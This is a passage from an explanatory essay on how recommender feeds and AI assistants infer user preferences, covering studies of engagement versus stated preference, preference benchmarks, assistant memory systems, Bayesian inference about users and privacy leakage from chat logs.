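The newest-first tweets served as a baseline because people choose whom to follow. If someone follows angry accounts, the anger in their feed comes partly from that choice. Comparing the algorithm's selection with this baseline shows what the algorithm adds.

Overall, people liked the algorithm's tweets slightly better than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers vary). But they liked its political tweets less than the newest political tweets, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, both by 0.24, and they left readers feeling worse about that side. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the newest-first one.

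This is good evidence that engagement and stated preference differ on politics. It is weaker evidence for the common complaint that engagement ranking gives people feeds they don't want, because people slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall. However, a system with years of data on someone's behaviour should beat a list of the latest posts by more than 0.06.

Milli and colleagues then tried ranking by stated preference. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten from the pool of about twenty. The new feeds were happier, less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. And although hostility towards the reader's own side fell, hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour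 of less hostile tweets did much to fix both problems. The experiment couldn't show whether people would have welcomed civil tweets from opponents, because the pool was so small and half of it had been picked for engagement.

A newer study suggests that people's replies can mislead X's algorithm. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feeds of 715 American users of X with the values they had reported in a questionnaire, such as tolerance or hedonism. Posts from accounts people followed tended to reflect their values, but posts the algorithm promoted tended to go against them. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the clear mismatch was in replies. They made up only 6.8% of interactions, but people often replied to posts that offended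 their values, and the algorithm apparently learned a lot from those replies.

The study was observational and its data come from autumn 2024, but Nikita Bier, formerly X's head of product, supports the explanation. In a post on X that 404 Media quotes, Bier wrote that the model predicting replies had been the largest cause of what users call ragebait, because people who replied angrily were shown more of it. Bier said that X had since given predicted replies to friends' posts a fifteenfold boost, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If so, X's engineers reduced the problem by working out which replies were friendly, without asking anyone about their values.

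An experiment on the social network Bluesky around the 2024 American election suggests that a feed can be less divisive without being less enjoyable. The researchers built an engagement-based feed and another that gave less room to extreme users. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* reports that the second feed contained less divisive content and that people enjoyed the platform more. According to Northwestern (2026), people with a newest-first feed also had a positive experience and saw less contentious content.

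### What people reward in AI responses

Users can tell AI assistants what they want, but that may not solve the problem. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested how well such statements match what people reward. It used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 with 1,396 participants. They first rated, from 0 to 100, how important it was that an AI model be factual, creative, safe and so on. Each then held a few conversations. Up to four models answered the participant's opening message, and the participant rated every answer without first having to choose a criterion. The analysis covers 29,347 responses from 21 models.

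Chen and colleagues tested whether people who say they care about factual answers rate factual answers more highly, and found that the result depended on how they measured "factual". They first used features of the text, counting numbers and capitalised words for factual and informative content, and cautionary phrases for safety. By these measures, people's stated priorities made almost no difference to their ratings. The average effect across seven attributes was 0.09 points on a 100-point scale, which is indistinguishable from zero.

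The researchers then measured each model's reputation using other participants' opinions of it. People who prioritised factuality did tend to give higher ratings to answers from models that others thought were factual. When a person's priority was a typical step higher, a typical step up in the model's reputation raised their rating by an additional 0.85 points. In the same analysis, the text measures had zero effect. The reputation effect is small, but it disappeared when the researchers matched each priority with the reputation for a different attribute, so it doesn't come merely from everyone liking good models.

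Counting capital letters is probably a poor way to measure factuality, since the count had hardly any relation to how factual people thought an answer was. Without that comparison, a naive reading of the study would have been that people don't know what they want from an AI.

Length had a much larger effect than any of these priorities. Among answers to the same message, a typical increase in length went with a rating 5.56 points higher, although the survey did not ask about length. People also perceived longer answers as more factual. Specific complaints were more informative here than general priorities. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more.

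Chen and colleagues tried to predict which of two answers a person would rate higher in a conversation not used to train the model. A simple model that treated everyone alike was right 65.8% of the time. None of the four ways of adding people's stated priorities detectably improved its accuracy. The largest gain from any personal information was 0.13 percentage points, from the person's written feedback on other conversations. Adding demographic facts made the predictions worse. A more flexible model that still treated everyone alike was 1.11 points more accurate than the simple one.

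The researchers found stable differences in what people wanted, especially in how much they valued length, but a median of six conversations per person was too few to measure anyone's preferences reliably. When they estimated each person's preferences separately from two random halves of that person's conversations, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.02. Simulations showed that a correlation this low is expected with so little data, even if people really do differ.

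The ratings also date from late 2023, when models were far weaker than today's, and the median answer in the dataset was 57 words long. People who now receive pages of text may no longer prefer longer answers. However, Chen and colleagues cite a follow-up that brought back 530 of the participants two years later. It also found only marginal gains from training a model on an individual's own preferences rather than on everyone's.

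### The case for trusting behaviour

Economists have long preferred behaviour to questionnaires as evidence of what people want. Survey answers may fail to predict what people do, and may reflect what they think the researcher wants to hear, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge. Respondents can also rate everything as important without having to choose. Participants in PRISM rated the importance of helpfulness at 89.6 out of 100 and of factuality at 88.7, which gives a developer almost no guidance on what to give up when the two conflict.

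Stated preferences can also be aspirational. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 young Americans who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with unreliable sources. The researchers left out four people who had no such gap, so the study doesn't show how common the gap is. To make participants less anxious to look good, the researchers asked them to put together a feed for a fictional person. The resulting feeds had more reliable sources, and participants considered them more satisfying than one designed for engagement. But people tend to be more high-minded when choosing for others than for themselves, so these feeds may be aspirational too.

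A deeper objection to the two-sided model is that Kleinberg and colleagues treat the deliberate side's preferences as the person's "actual" preferences and give no weight to the impulsive side's pleasure. Their results depend on this assumption. In the numerical example, each unwanted item lowers the user's utility by 1. If the user also got a pleasure worth 1 from each of those items, the two would cancel out and the longer visits would be harmless. Someone who likes trashy videos but says in a survey that they would rather watch documentaries may have poor self-control, or may just be a little embarrassed by their taste. A company that gives them documentaries has decided on their behalf that the first explanation is right, which is paternalistic. Infante and colleagues made much the same objection to economists who look for consistent preferences beneath people's inconsistent choices.

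Experimental evidence partly supports both sides. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, so a model of their preferences that gives no weight to this enjoyment is incomplete. But they felt their time was better spent with the second kind. They were also more willing to pay for that service and more inclined to use it again, so it is hard to argue that its recommendations merely imposed the researchers' taste.

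The charge of paternalism is stronger against feeds that aim at some wider social good. Ranking by stated preference showed Twitter users fewer posts from their political opponents, and Epstein worries that feeds which follow people's values closely could create "value echo chambers". Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) quotes Michael Bernstein, senior author on the study of X, as wanting feeds to "mend social disagreements rather than make them worse". That might be good for a country, but a feed that mixes in opponents' posts which people neither click on nor ask for reflects its designers' idea of healthy debate, and its designers should defend it on those grounds.

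The charge of paternalism has little force when the platform does what the user asks, just as a host isn't being paternalistic by moving the chips at a guest's request. Ranking by engagement also depends on the company's judgement, since someone there has to decide how many likes a reply is worth, so it isn't a neutral alternative. The charge is strongest when a platform silently overrides someone's behaviour based on a guess about their better self.

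### Preferences that form during the choice

People often don't yet have a preference for behaviour or words to reveal, although both sides have so far assumed that they do. Someone buying their first hiking boots can tell an assistant their size and budget, but if they have never heard of lugs (the ridges on the sole), they can't say how deep they want them, and asking again won't help.

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, divide a product's features into three kinds. People can immediately state a preference about some features, such as price. They need to see examples before they can judge others, such as neckline style, and they need an explanation for the rest, such as the difference between two fabrics. In a study of 25 people who imagined buying a sweater, every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one of ten features. Participants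 could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

The researchers then built CoShop, a test in which an AI agent talks to a simulated shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, and the agent succeeds only if it is the item the shopper was secretly after, which is the last thing a real customer bought or rated highly. The shopper is aware of only a few preferences at first and becomes aware of others when the agent asks the right question, shows a suitable example or explains something.

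None of the five models tested scored above 56% in any of the three catalogues (clothes, films and books). Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received the full list of preferences at the start, but the team of agent and shopper found it only 27.6% of the time after a conversation, so searching wasn't the main difficulty. The agents asked many questions but gave a median of zero technical explanations. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to ask shoppers to confirm things they had already said. Replacing one smaller model's item descriptions with complete ones raised the team's accuracy from 36% to 46%. Giving two of the models the shopper's past ratings brought no significant benefit.

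That last result matters for judging behavioural records, because a record of past purchases can't contain a preference the shopper hasn't formed yet. But CoShop is closer to revealed preference than it looks. Its simulated shoppers discover what they want, but they never change their minds, because each one's target is fixed from the start as a recorded purchase. If the real customer bought the wrong boots, the benchmark rewards an agent for recommending them again. The tested models are also no longer their makers' strongest, so the scores are better evidence of how agents tend to fail than of what the best ones can do now.

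*AcCoRD* (2026) describes a later benchmark that relaxes some of these assumptions. Its simulated shoppers have a few preferences for niche options that a customer would be unlikely to mention unprompted. Some shoppers also want things that don't exist, and fall back on something else.

### Separating impulse, considered choice and presentation

Suppose the woman with the faulty bicycle fixes her gears, and a video app then logs that she finished six videos of cycling crashes in a row. She may have wanted to watch all six, or she may have meant to stop after one and failed. The app may also have played them automatically while she was washing up. The log would be the same in each case, but a better user model would have to treat the cases differently.

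The effect of presentation is the easiest to isolate, because a platform can change the presentation without changing the videos. If a viewer who watched six crash videos with autoplay on stops after one with autoplay off, the other five were weak evidence that she likes watching crashes. An assistant could similarly vary the length of its answers. In later turns of the PRISM conversations, participants compared two answers from the same model, and longer answers still tended to get higher ratings. To find out whether someone wants more information or is just impressed by more words, the assistant would have to give the same information at different lengths.

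Impulse is harder to identify, since the platform has to know what a user would have chosen with time to think. To find out, it can ask her how long she wants to spend on the app and compare her answer with how long she actually spends. It can also remind her to take a break. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, reminders shorten visits a lot when the content is very moreish and may do little otherwise.

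Considered choices tend to take some effort or planning, such as searching for a video, following an account or coming back the next day for the second half. The platform influences even these choices. Milli and colleagues point out that people are more likely to follow accounts that the algorithm has already shown them. But a user model that discarded every effect of presentation would lose some of the first-time hiker's best-informed preferences, such as the preference for deep lugs, which came from an explanation. It would be more sensible to check whether the hiker still wants deep lugs after hearing the case for shallow ones, and again after a month of wearing the boots.

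## How could an AI assistant build a deeper model of its user?

An assistant can ask the hiker a month later whether the deep lugs were worth it, and it may still have the conversation in which the hiker chose them. It can also learn about more than the choice itself. The table gives invented examples of the evidence it might collect while helping someone buy boots.

| Evidence | Example | Another explanation |
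|---|---|---|
| Request | Asks for waterproof boots in size 38 | The boots are for a sister |
| Reason | Mentions that the last pair caused blisters | The last pair was simply too small |
| Correction | Tells the assistant to leave out leather | Leather is too warm for this one trip |
| Rejected draft | Deletes half of a complaint to the shop | The shop's form has a word limit |
| Delegated choice | Lets the assistant pick any pair under €150 | The hiker is in a hurry |
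| Mail, calendar or screen | Has a booking for a mountain hut | A friend made the booking and forwarded it |

A video feed gets little of this information. The reasons people give are probably the most useful item on the list, because they show which features of a situation mattered to the person. In the coffee-and-tea example, the receipts could not show that the second purchase was for a guest, but a shopper might mention the guest to an assistant in passing. However, each signal has a second explanation, and an assistant that picks the wrong one can form a detailed but mistaken picture of its user.

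### What assistants could use in late 2026

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the sources ChatGPT can use to personalise its answers. These depend on the user's plan and region, and include past chats, saved memories, standing instructions from the user, stored files, and the content of connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT looks for context when it is likely to improve the answer, rather than searching all of them every time. It can show the user which chat or email contributed, although OpenAI warns that the display may leave out some factors.

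Google's Gemini can use even more of a person's past if the person allows it. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) announced that users can connect it to Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. Google also lists Calendar, Drive, Maps and Shopping as sources. When Woodward, a vice president at Google, used the feature in the queue at a tyre shop, Gemini suggested all-weather tyres because of family road trips it found in Photos, and read the van's number plate from a picture. The feature is in beta for adults with personal accounts, and Google doesn't offer it in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Nigeria.

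Anthropic's assistant, Claude, has memory on by default for individual users (Anthropic, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*). It saves sensitive topics only if the user turns on that option. Claude can search past chats and carry context from them into new conversations and into tasks in Cowork, another Anthropic product (Anthropic, *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*). Users can also connect Gmail and Google Calendar. By August 2026, Claude could send emails in Gmail and manage files in Google Drive (Android Authority, *Claude Cowork will now remember your conversations with chat*, 2026).

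OpenAI's *Chronicle* describes a feature of Codex, the company's coding assistant, that also captures the screen. It turns the captures into written memories and deletes captures older than six hours. The feature launched as an opt-in preview for ChatGPT Pro subscribers on Apple computers and wasn't available in the EU, the UK or Switzerland, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now watches your screen to remember what you're working on*.

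ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude could all use past conversations and, with permission, email. But an assistant can have access to this data without inferring preferences from it. For example, it could open a mailbox to look up a flight number and learn nothing about what its user likes.

### Inferring a cause

If a user keeps skipping videos about running, a feed can respond by showing fewer of them. An assistant could also try to work out the reason, such as a knee injury.

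Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. The observer multiplies the odds of a cause by how many times more likely the evidence is if the cause is real than if it isn't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of users have a knee injury, so the odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Suppose also that injured users are twice as likely as other users to skip running videos, and twenty times as likely to ask the assistant about knee pain.

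| Evidence | Odds of injury | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Skips running videos | 2 to 19 | about 10% |
| Asks about knee pain | 20 to 19 | 51% |
| Both | 40 to 19 | 68% |

Most of the increase in probability comes from the question. The skips alone barely change the probability, because many people with healthy knees find running videos dull. Combined with the question, they raise it by another 17 percentage points.

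The factor of twenty depends on how often people ask on someone else's behalf. It would be right if 20% of injured users asked about knee pain and only 1% of uninjured users did. If 4% of uninjured users asked, perhaps for a parent or a patient, the factor would fall to five. The two pieces of evidence together would then give odds of 10 to 19, or a probability of 34%. An assistant that underestimates how often people ask for others will infer far too many injuries.

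Multiplying the two factors also assumes that the evidence is independent. Among injured users, those who skip the videos must be no more likely than others to ask the question, and the same must hold among uninjured users. But a healthy user might do both because their father hurt his knee while running. In the extreme case, everyone who asks about knee pain also skips running videos, so the skips add no further evidence and the probability stays at 51%.

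Knowing why a user skips running videos helps with predictions that a record of skips can't support. An injured runner may well want the videos again in three months, while someone bored with running probably won't. But the injury alone doesn't determine what the user wants. One injured runner may want rehabilitation exercises, and another may want to hear nothing about knees or running until the spring.

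The arithmetic also works only for explanations that a person or model has thought of. Woodward gives the example of a parent with hundreds of photos taken at a golf course. Gemini might conclude that the parent loves golf, when the parent is there out of love for a son who plays. If Gemini doesn't consider that the parent might have a child who golfs, more photos would strengthen the mistake. Woodward suggests that the user tell Gemini they don't like golf, which is quick but requires the user to notice the error.

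### General User Models

In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) built a system that makes inferences like these from whatever appears on a person's computer. It starts with observations, raw records such as an email or a description of a screenshot. A language model turns these into propositions, plain sentences about the user, and gives each one a confidence from 0 to 1. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, "User is invited to friend's wedding" gets 1.0 because the invitation is visible there. The proposition that the user needs to buy or rent a suit gets 0.4 because it is a guess. The system stores each proposition with its observations and a written explanation, so a person can check where it came from.

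New observations pass through four modules:

- **Audit** decides whether the user would expect the system to record the information at all. It consults what the system already knows about the user's habits, such as never sharing passwords, and blocks a bank login.
- **Propose** writes an explanation of how the observation bears on the user, then the proposition, then the confidence. Shaikh and colleagues have the language model state its confidence in words because the probabilities it computes internally are often too high.
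- **Retrieve** looks for older propositions on the same subject. A keyword search finds candidates, and a language model sorts them into identical, similar and unrelated.
- **Revise** rewrites the old propositions in light of the new ones and adjusts their confidence, which can go down as well as up.

Each step can go wrong. In one of the paper's examples, Revise receives the proposition that the user periodically views ice cream recipes while writing, and a new one that the user messaged such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. Both have a confidence of 6 out of 10, but Revise turns them into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10. Under Bayes' rule, two independent clues that would each raise a probability from 50% to 60% would together raise it to only about 69%. The revised proposition also claims more than either original, since someone can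 look at a recipe during a planned break. The language model produced the 10 through something like judgement, and the system has no separate calculation to check it against.

Each proposition also has a decay score for how quickly it goes stale. When the system searches its propositions, it multiplies the relevance of each one by

exp(−2 × decay score × age in days)

Shaikh and colleagues describe this score in two incompatible ways. In one passage, being a PhD student scores 1.0 because it changes slowly, and debugging a memory leak scores 0.6 because it will soon be over. With those scores, the formula would cut the relevance of the PhD by 86% in a day and that of the debugging by 70%. The formula therefore makes sense only if stable facts get low scores. Yet even a score of 0.1 leaves 82% of the relevance after one day and only 14% after ten. Applications can switch the decay off, and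 would have to for lasting preferences such as a taste in music.

### How accurate were the propositions?

In the first test, 18 people, most of them from a university, let the system read their last 200 emails. Each person then judged whether propositions about them, sampled from all levels of confidence, were true. They accepted 76% of the full system's propositions, including every one with the highest confidence.

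But a system can be accurate by making safe statements, such as its inference that one person was "aware of the risks associated with investing". The study didn't measure how many of one participant's propositions would have been equally true of another. Versions of the system without retrieval, or without retrieval and revision, were right 73% and 74% of the time, not significantly different from the full version. People still preferred the full version's propositions, which won 62% of comparisons, against 46% and 42% for the other two.

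Shaikh and colleagues also measured how accurate the system's confidence levels were, using the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower is better. The full system scored 0.17 and the version without retrieval scored 0.36. Someone who knew the overall accuracy in advance and gave every proposition a 76% chance would have scored 0.18, so the full system's confidence levels were only slightly more informative than a constant. Most of the error came from underconfidence, which is safer than overconfidence in software that may act on its guesses.

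In the second test, the system monitored five people's screens for five days. It only collected data on the first day, and over the next four an assistant called Gumbo used the propositions to offer unprompted help. Participants judged 79% of the propositions they saw to be accurate, but the system's confidence estimates had a Brier score of 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every proposition a 50% chance. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the system can write true propositions about people than that its confidence estimates show which ones are true.

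Gumbo had to decide when a suggestion was worth an interruption. It weighed the chance P that the suggestion was useful, its benefit B, the cost F of a useless interruption and the cost M of staying silent when help was wanted. It interrupted if

P × B − (1 − P) × F > −P × M

With invented values of P = 0.4, B = 5, F = 3 and M = 1, the left side is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 and the right side is −0.4, so Gumbo would make the suggestion. The language model estimated all four values from the propositions, so a mistake about the user could distort both the suggestion and the decision to make it. So many suggestions passed the test that the researchers also limited Gumbo to one a minute.

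Participants rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. Gumbo gave one person a moving plan that took account of a roommate, a budget and worries about the move, although half of the relevant conversation wasn't in English. Another person enjoyed planning trips, so Gumbo offered ideas for a honeymoon without drawing up a full itinerary. It had inferred which work that person wanted to hand over, which a list of past hotels wouldn't show. All five participants knew the researchers directly or through a mutual acquaintance, and two wanted to keep using a version of the system.

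Participants could easily see how the system had inferred facts such as where they worked. They found it harder to see how it had reached judgements such as "P4 is unhappy with their job", even though the participant had marked that one correct. It is also unclear how an assistant should act on such a judgement, since someone who is unhappy at work may want a new job, a better manager or a holiday.

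### How memory works

A language model doesn't normally change between conversations. For an assistant to remember a user, the product has to store text about them and add the relevant parts to a later prompt. It therefore has to select what to store, usually before the user asks the questions that the text will help answer.

ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, mostly saved information when the user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI's *Dreaming* compares this to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot the rest. Since 2025, a background process has also built a picture of the user from past chats. The 2026 version revises its entries as time passes. After July, "You're going to Singapore" becomes "You went to Singapore", so a user who is back in California and wants a takeaway shouldn't get suggestions for restaurants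 in Singapore. According to Android Authority, Claude's memory used to summarise conversations after they ended, and since August 2026 it has added topics during the chat.

Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own scores for the change.

| Test | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
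| Staying accurate over time | 52.2% | 75.1% |

These are large gains in a year. Acting on the user's preferences was still harder than remembering facts about the user, and failed in nearly three tests out of ten.

Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *PERSONAMEM-V2*, show how developers can train a model to write better notes. Their system splits a long chat history into chunks and reads one at a time. After each chunk it rewrites a single set of notes, using only the chunk and the previous notes:

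new notes = model(next chunk, old notes)

The notes can't exceed about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the history runs to 32,000. At the end, the model must answer a question about the user from the notes alone. If the answer fits the user, training reinforces the whole series of rewrites that led to it. The model never sees the question while taking notes, so it has to learn what tends to matter later. The notes are readable, and one example mentions a mild pollen allergy and a liking for photography in shaded parks. But if the model omits a detail from an early version, later versions can't recover it.

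### Requests stored as traits

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) tested how well models write such notes from real conversations. They had a language model extract lasting facts and preferences from the chats of 47 real users and 30 simulated ones, and three people judged whether the chats supported each item. The judges found problems with an additional 22% of the items from real conversations compared with simulated ones. Tests on simulated users, which are common in this field, therefore make the task look easier than it is.

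A language model then sorted the 1,225 doubtful cases by type. In 54% of them, the extractor had inferred a stable trait from thin evidence. For instance, it recorded that a user was learning French after a single translation request. In another 16%, it had mistaken the content of a task for a fact about the user, such as recording that someone had five years of marketing experience based on a made-up cover letter.

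Many of these errors seem fixable. The researchers trained a small model on the human judgements to flag doubtful items, and had the extractor revise or remove them. In a trial with 250 items, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%. The notes therefore fitted the evidence better, but the trial doesn't show that they became more useful. For example, "once asked for a French translation" is much safer than "is learning French", but it gives an assistant much less to work with.

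In *PGMem*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) try to prevent the same mistake by storing states and traits separately. A state is something true of the user at one moment, such as wanting a quiet evening, and a trait is a pattern the system infers from several conversations. The system links both to the events they are based on and labels how items relate, such as when one supports, contradicts or replaces another.

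In the paper's example, a user likes lively pubs with beer, later stops drinking, and then mentions that a visit to a pub made this harder. A simple search for places to go out might find the old enthusiasm for pubs, because the words match so well. Choi and colleagues score each stored item by how well the rest of the record backs it up:

validity = (supporting items + α) / (supporting items + contradicting items + 2α)

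Here α is a small constant that keeps scores away from 0 and 1 when there is little evidence. If α is 1, an item that three others support and one contradicts scores 4/6, or 67%. If one supports it and three contradict it, it scores 33%. By default, the final ranking weights validity and relevance equally. The system also drops an outdated preference entirely when its search also finds the replacement, so it should suggest somewhere without alcohol. But because the formula only counts items, a firm decision to stop drinking has no more weight than an offhand remark.

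This system answered 46% of the questions correctly over long histories on an earlier version of Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, which had four options per question. The best rival memory system got 43%, and giving the model the entire history produced only 34%. When the researchers removed the states and traits, the system's score fell to 39%. Over shorter histories, the full system led the best rival by only 0.2 points. The tests used simulated dialogues and very small language models, which depend more on a well-organised memory than ChatGPT or Claude would.

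A correct memory can be a nuisance if the assistant brings it up at the wrong time. When Zhang and colleagues showed people a new prompt together with facts about a user, each person considered about 20% of the facts relevant. Language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose 40% to 60%. One small model treated a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question until the researchers trained it on human judgements. Even when models received only the facts that people considered relevant, the judges found 54.6% of the personalised responses no better than generic ones. The judges weren't the users, who might have noticed benefits that a stranger would miss.

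### Whose preference is it?

PersonaMem-v2 tests whether a model can pick up preferences that users never state directly. It contains simulated chat histories for 1,000 invented people, who have more than 20,000 preferences between them. For example, someone might ask for help wording an email that happens to mention what they like to eat. Later the same person asks for advice, and the model has to choose among four sensible answers, only one of which fits this user. Other questions require a free response, which a language model marks.

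In 2025, Jiang and colleagues tested OpenAI models on multiple-choice questions with four options. The models scored between 37% and 48%, compared with 25% for guessing. The chat version of GPT-5 got 45.6%. A far smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task got 53.8% when it read the full conversation history and 55.2% when it relied on its own notes. Cutting the history to a quarter of its length by removing irrelevant conversations didn't significantly help the OpenAI models, so they seem to have had more trouble interpreting the evidence than finding it.

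| Kind of preference | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fits a stereotype of the person | 48.9% |
| Neutral | 41.6% |
| Goes against the stereotype | 33.0% |
| The user's own | 42.1% |
| Someone else's, mentioned by the user | 17.5% |

In terms of the knee example, the models relied too much on the starting odds for people of a certain kind and too little on what this person had written. They did worst when the user was reporting someone else's tastes. The 17.5% has a wide margin of error (±11.7 points), but it is so low that the models may often have attributed the other person's preference to the user, which is worse than inferring no preference at all.

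These models are more than a year old and much weaker than the best current ones. GPT-5 also wrote the conversations and helped decide which questions were good enough to keep. A high score would show that a model can recover preferences another model planted in a text. Zhang and colleagues show that real people leave messier clues.

### Choosing what to ask

When the evidence fits several explanations, an assistant can ask the user. Asking about everything would be tiresome, so it needs a way to choose its questions.

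An assistant could choose questions that are likely to rule out the most possibilities. Suppose it has eight equally likely guesses about what a user wants from a restaurant. A yes-or-no question that splits them evenly always leaves four. A question that singles out one of the eight leaves 6.25 on average, because the answer is usually "no". In information theory, the even split gives 1 bit of information and the other question gives about 0.54.

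An assistant choosing what to ask should also consider how bad each mistake would be. Suppose one user in eight can't stand spicy food, and a spicy recommendation would lower such a user's satisfaction by 10 points. The expected loss from recommending spicy food without asking is 10/8, or 1.25 points. If half of users prefer casual restaurants and half prefer formal ones, but a wrong guess lowers satisfaction by only 1 point, the expected loss is 0.5. If the annoyance of each question also lowers satisfaction by 1 point, only the question about spice is worth asking, although it gives less information. Similarly, an assistant that would recommend the same gentle stretches to everyone has no reason to ask whether a user's knee hurts.

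*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models ask good questions. A simulated user had up to three hidden preferences and revealed them only in answer to a question. The assistant could ask up to ten questions, one at a time, and drafted a full response after each answer. It succeeded as soon as a draft satisfied every preference.

In one case, a user who avoids spicy food was looking for restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o-mini started with broad questions and asked about dietary restrictions on its third turn. Qwen2.5-7B learned that the user liked Indian food, then asked about regions of India, the dishes of Maharashtra and local festivals before reaching dietary restrictions on its fifth turn. Each of its questions followed naturally from the last answer, which makes for pleasant conversation but an inefficient search.

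Tsaknakis and colleagues summarise the success rates as 32% to 98%, depending on the task, though some of their results are lower. With three hidden preferences, all the models succeeded about 90% of the time on medical questions but only 20% to 50% of the time on shopping. The subject of the conversation seems to matter at least as much as the model. In the most common errors, the assistant asked the right question and learned a preference, but then contradicted it a few turns later or followed it only partly. All four models were small ones from 2023 and 2024, and newer models probably keep track of answers better. The simulated users always knew what they wanted and told the truth, which made the task easier than it would be with the first-time hiker.

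### Learning from edits and delegated choices

An assistant can learn what users prefer from the edits they already make, without interrupting them to ask. If it drafts an email and the user changes it before sending it, the assistant has two versions and a record of which one the user preferred, which is the kind of comparison the Bradley–Terry model uses.

Suppose a user edits ten draft emails, shortening eight and lengthening two. A model fitted to these edits would predict that the user prefers a shorter email 80% of the time. But if the eight shortened emails went to the user's manager and the other two to clients, the user has a clear preference for each audience, and the average describes neither. The assistant has to compare edits made in similar situations, which leaves it with fewer examples of each situation. It also has to work out why the user made a change, since a user who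 deletes a paragraph may want a shorter email or may have noticed that the paragraph was wrong.

A draft that the user sends unchanged is harder to interpret, because the user may have liked it or may have been too busy to fix it. An assistant could treat it as weak evidence of approval, much as Hu and colleagues treated an unwatched programme as weak evidence of a lack of interest.

Users' comments on drafts can be very informative. In a variant of their test, Tsaknakis and colleagues had the assistant show a summary with each question, and the simulated user could respond to either. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 64% to 100% on patent documents and from 71% to 98% on Wikipedia articles. The smallest improvement, for Claude 3.5 Haiku on Wikipedia articles, was from 67% to 80%. The simulated users had a list of preferences to compare the summary with, and real people rarely give such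 thorough feedback. Still, specific complaints were informative in the real conversations that Chen and colleagues studied.

Feedback without a reason is more ambiguous. Gumbo converted a thumbs-down into a statement that the user disliked the suggestion, and passed it on like any other observation. Participants complained that Gumbo sometimes suggested things they had already done. If they gave such a suggestion a thumbs-down, the system could have inferred that they disliked the idea, when they had liked it enough to do it already.

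An assistant can also mistake its own choices for the user's preferences. If a user lets it choose a plane seat and it picks the aisle, the confirmation will arrive in the user's email. If the assistant later reads the email for evidence of preferences, it could count the aisle seat as the user's choice. After a few trips, it would have a consistent record of aisle seats for someone who has never expressed a seat preference. To avoid this, it has to store who made each choice.

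## Do AI assistants already infer more than platforms do?

A system with detailed information about the woman with the faulty bicycle might be able to deduce her age, predict whether she will finish the next video, or predict whether she would pay €1,500 for an electric bicycle, though she has never looked at one. Deducing her age is an example of attribute inference, which means working out a fact that a person did not state. Predicting whether she will finish the video mainly requires a record of what she and people like her usually do. Predicting whether she would buy the electric bicycle is harder, because the system has no similar choice of hers to go on. A system can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the others, so each needs its own test.

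Researchers don't yet know whether AI assistants infer more about a person than YouTube does, because they have mostly compared language models with each other rather than with a platform's recommender. The evidence so far suggests that language models infer some facts about people better from chats than from searches or viewing histories, and other facts worse. They predict people's actions poorly unless developers train them on records of behaviour, which platforms own in huge quantities. In new situations, they predict the behaviour of groups well but that of individuals much less well.

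### Facts inferred from chats

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The participants donated their histories in February 2026 and answered a survey about themselves, so the researchers could check guesses about them against their answers.

The donated histories contained 1.24 million messages. Llama 3.3, an openly available language model, classified 34.5% of them as containing personal information, most often about work and education, habits, or mood and personality. Only 1.5% of these messages explicitly stated an age, and 0.3% a gender.

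The researchers had Llama remove every message in which users declared their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, to find out what a reader could infer without such statements. For example, it would remove a message in which a woman called herself a single mother of two, but keep a question about repaying a loan. Llama then guessed each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages.

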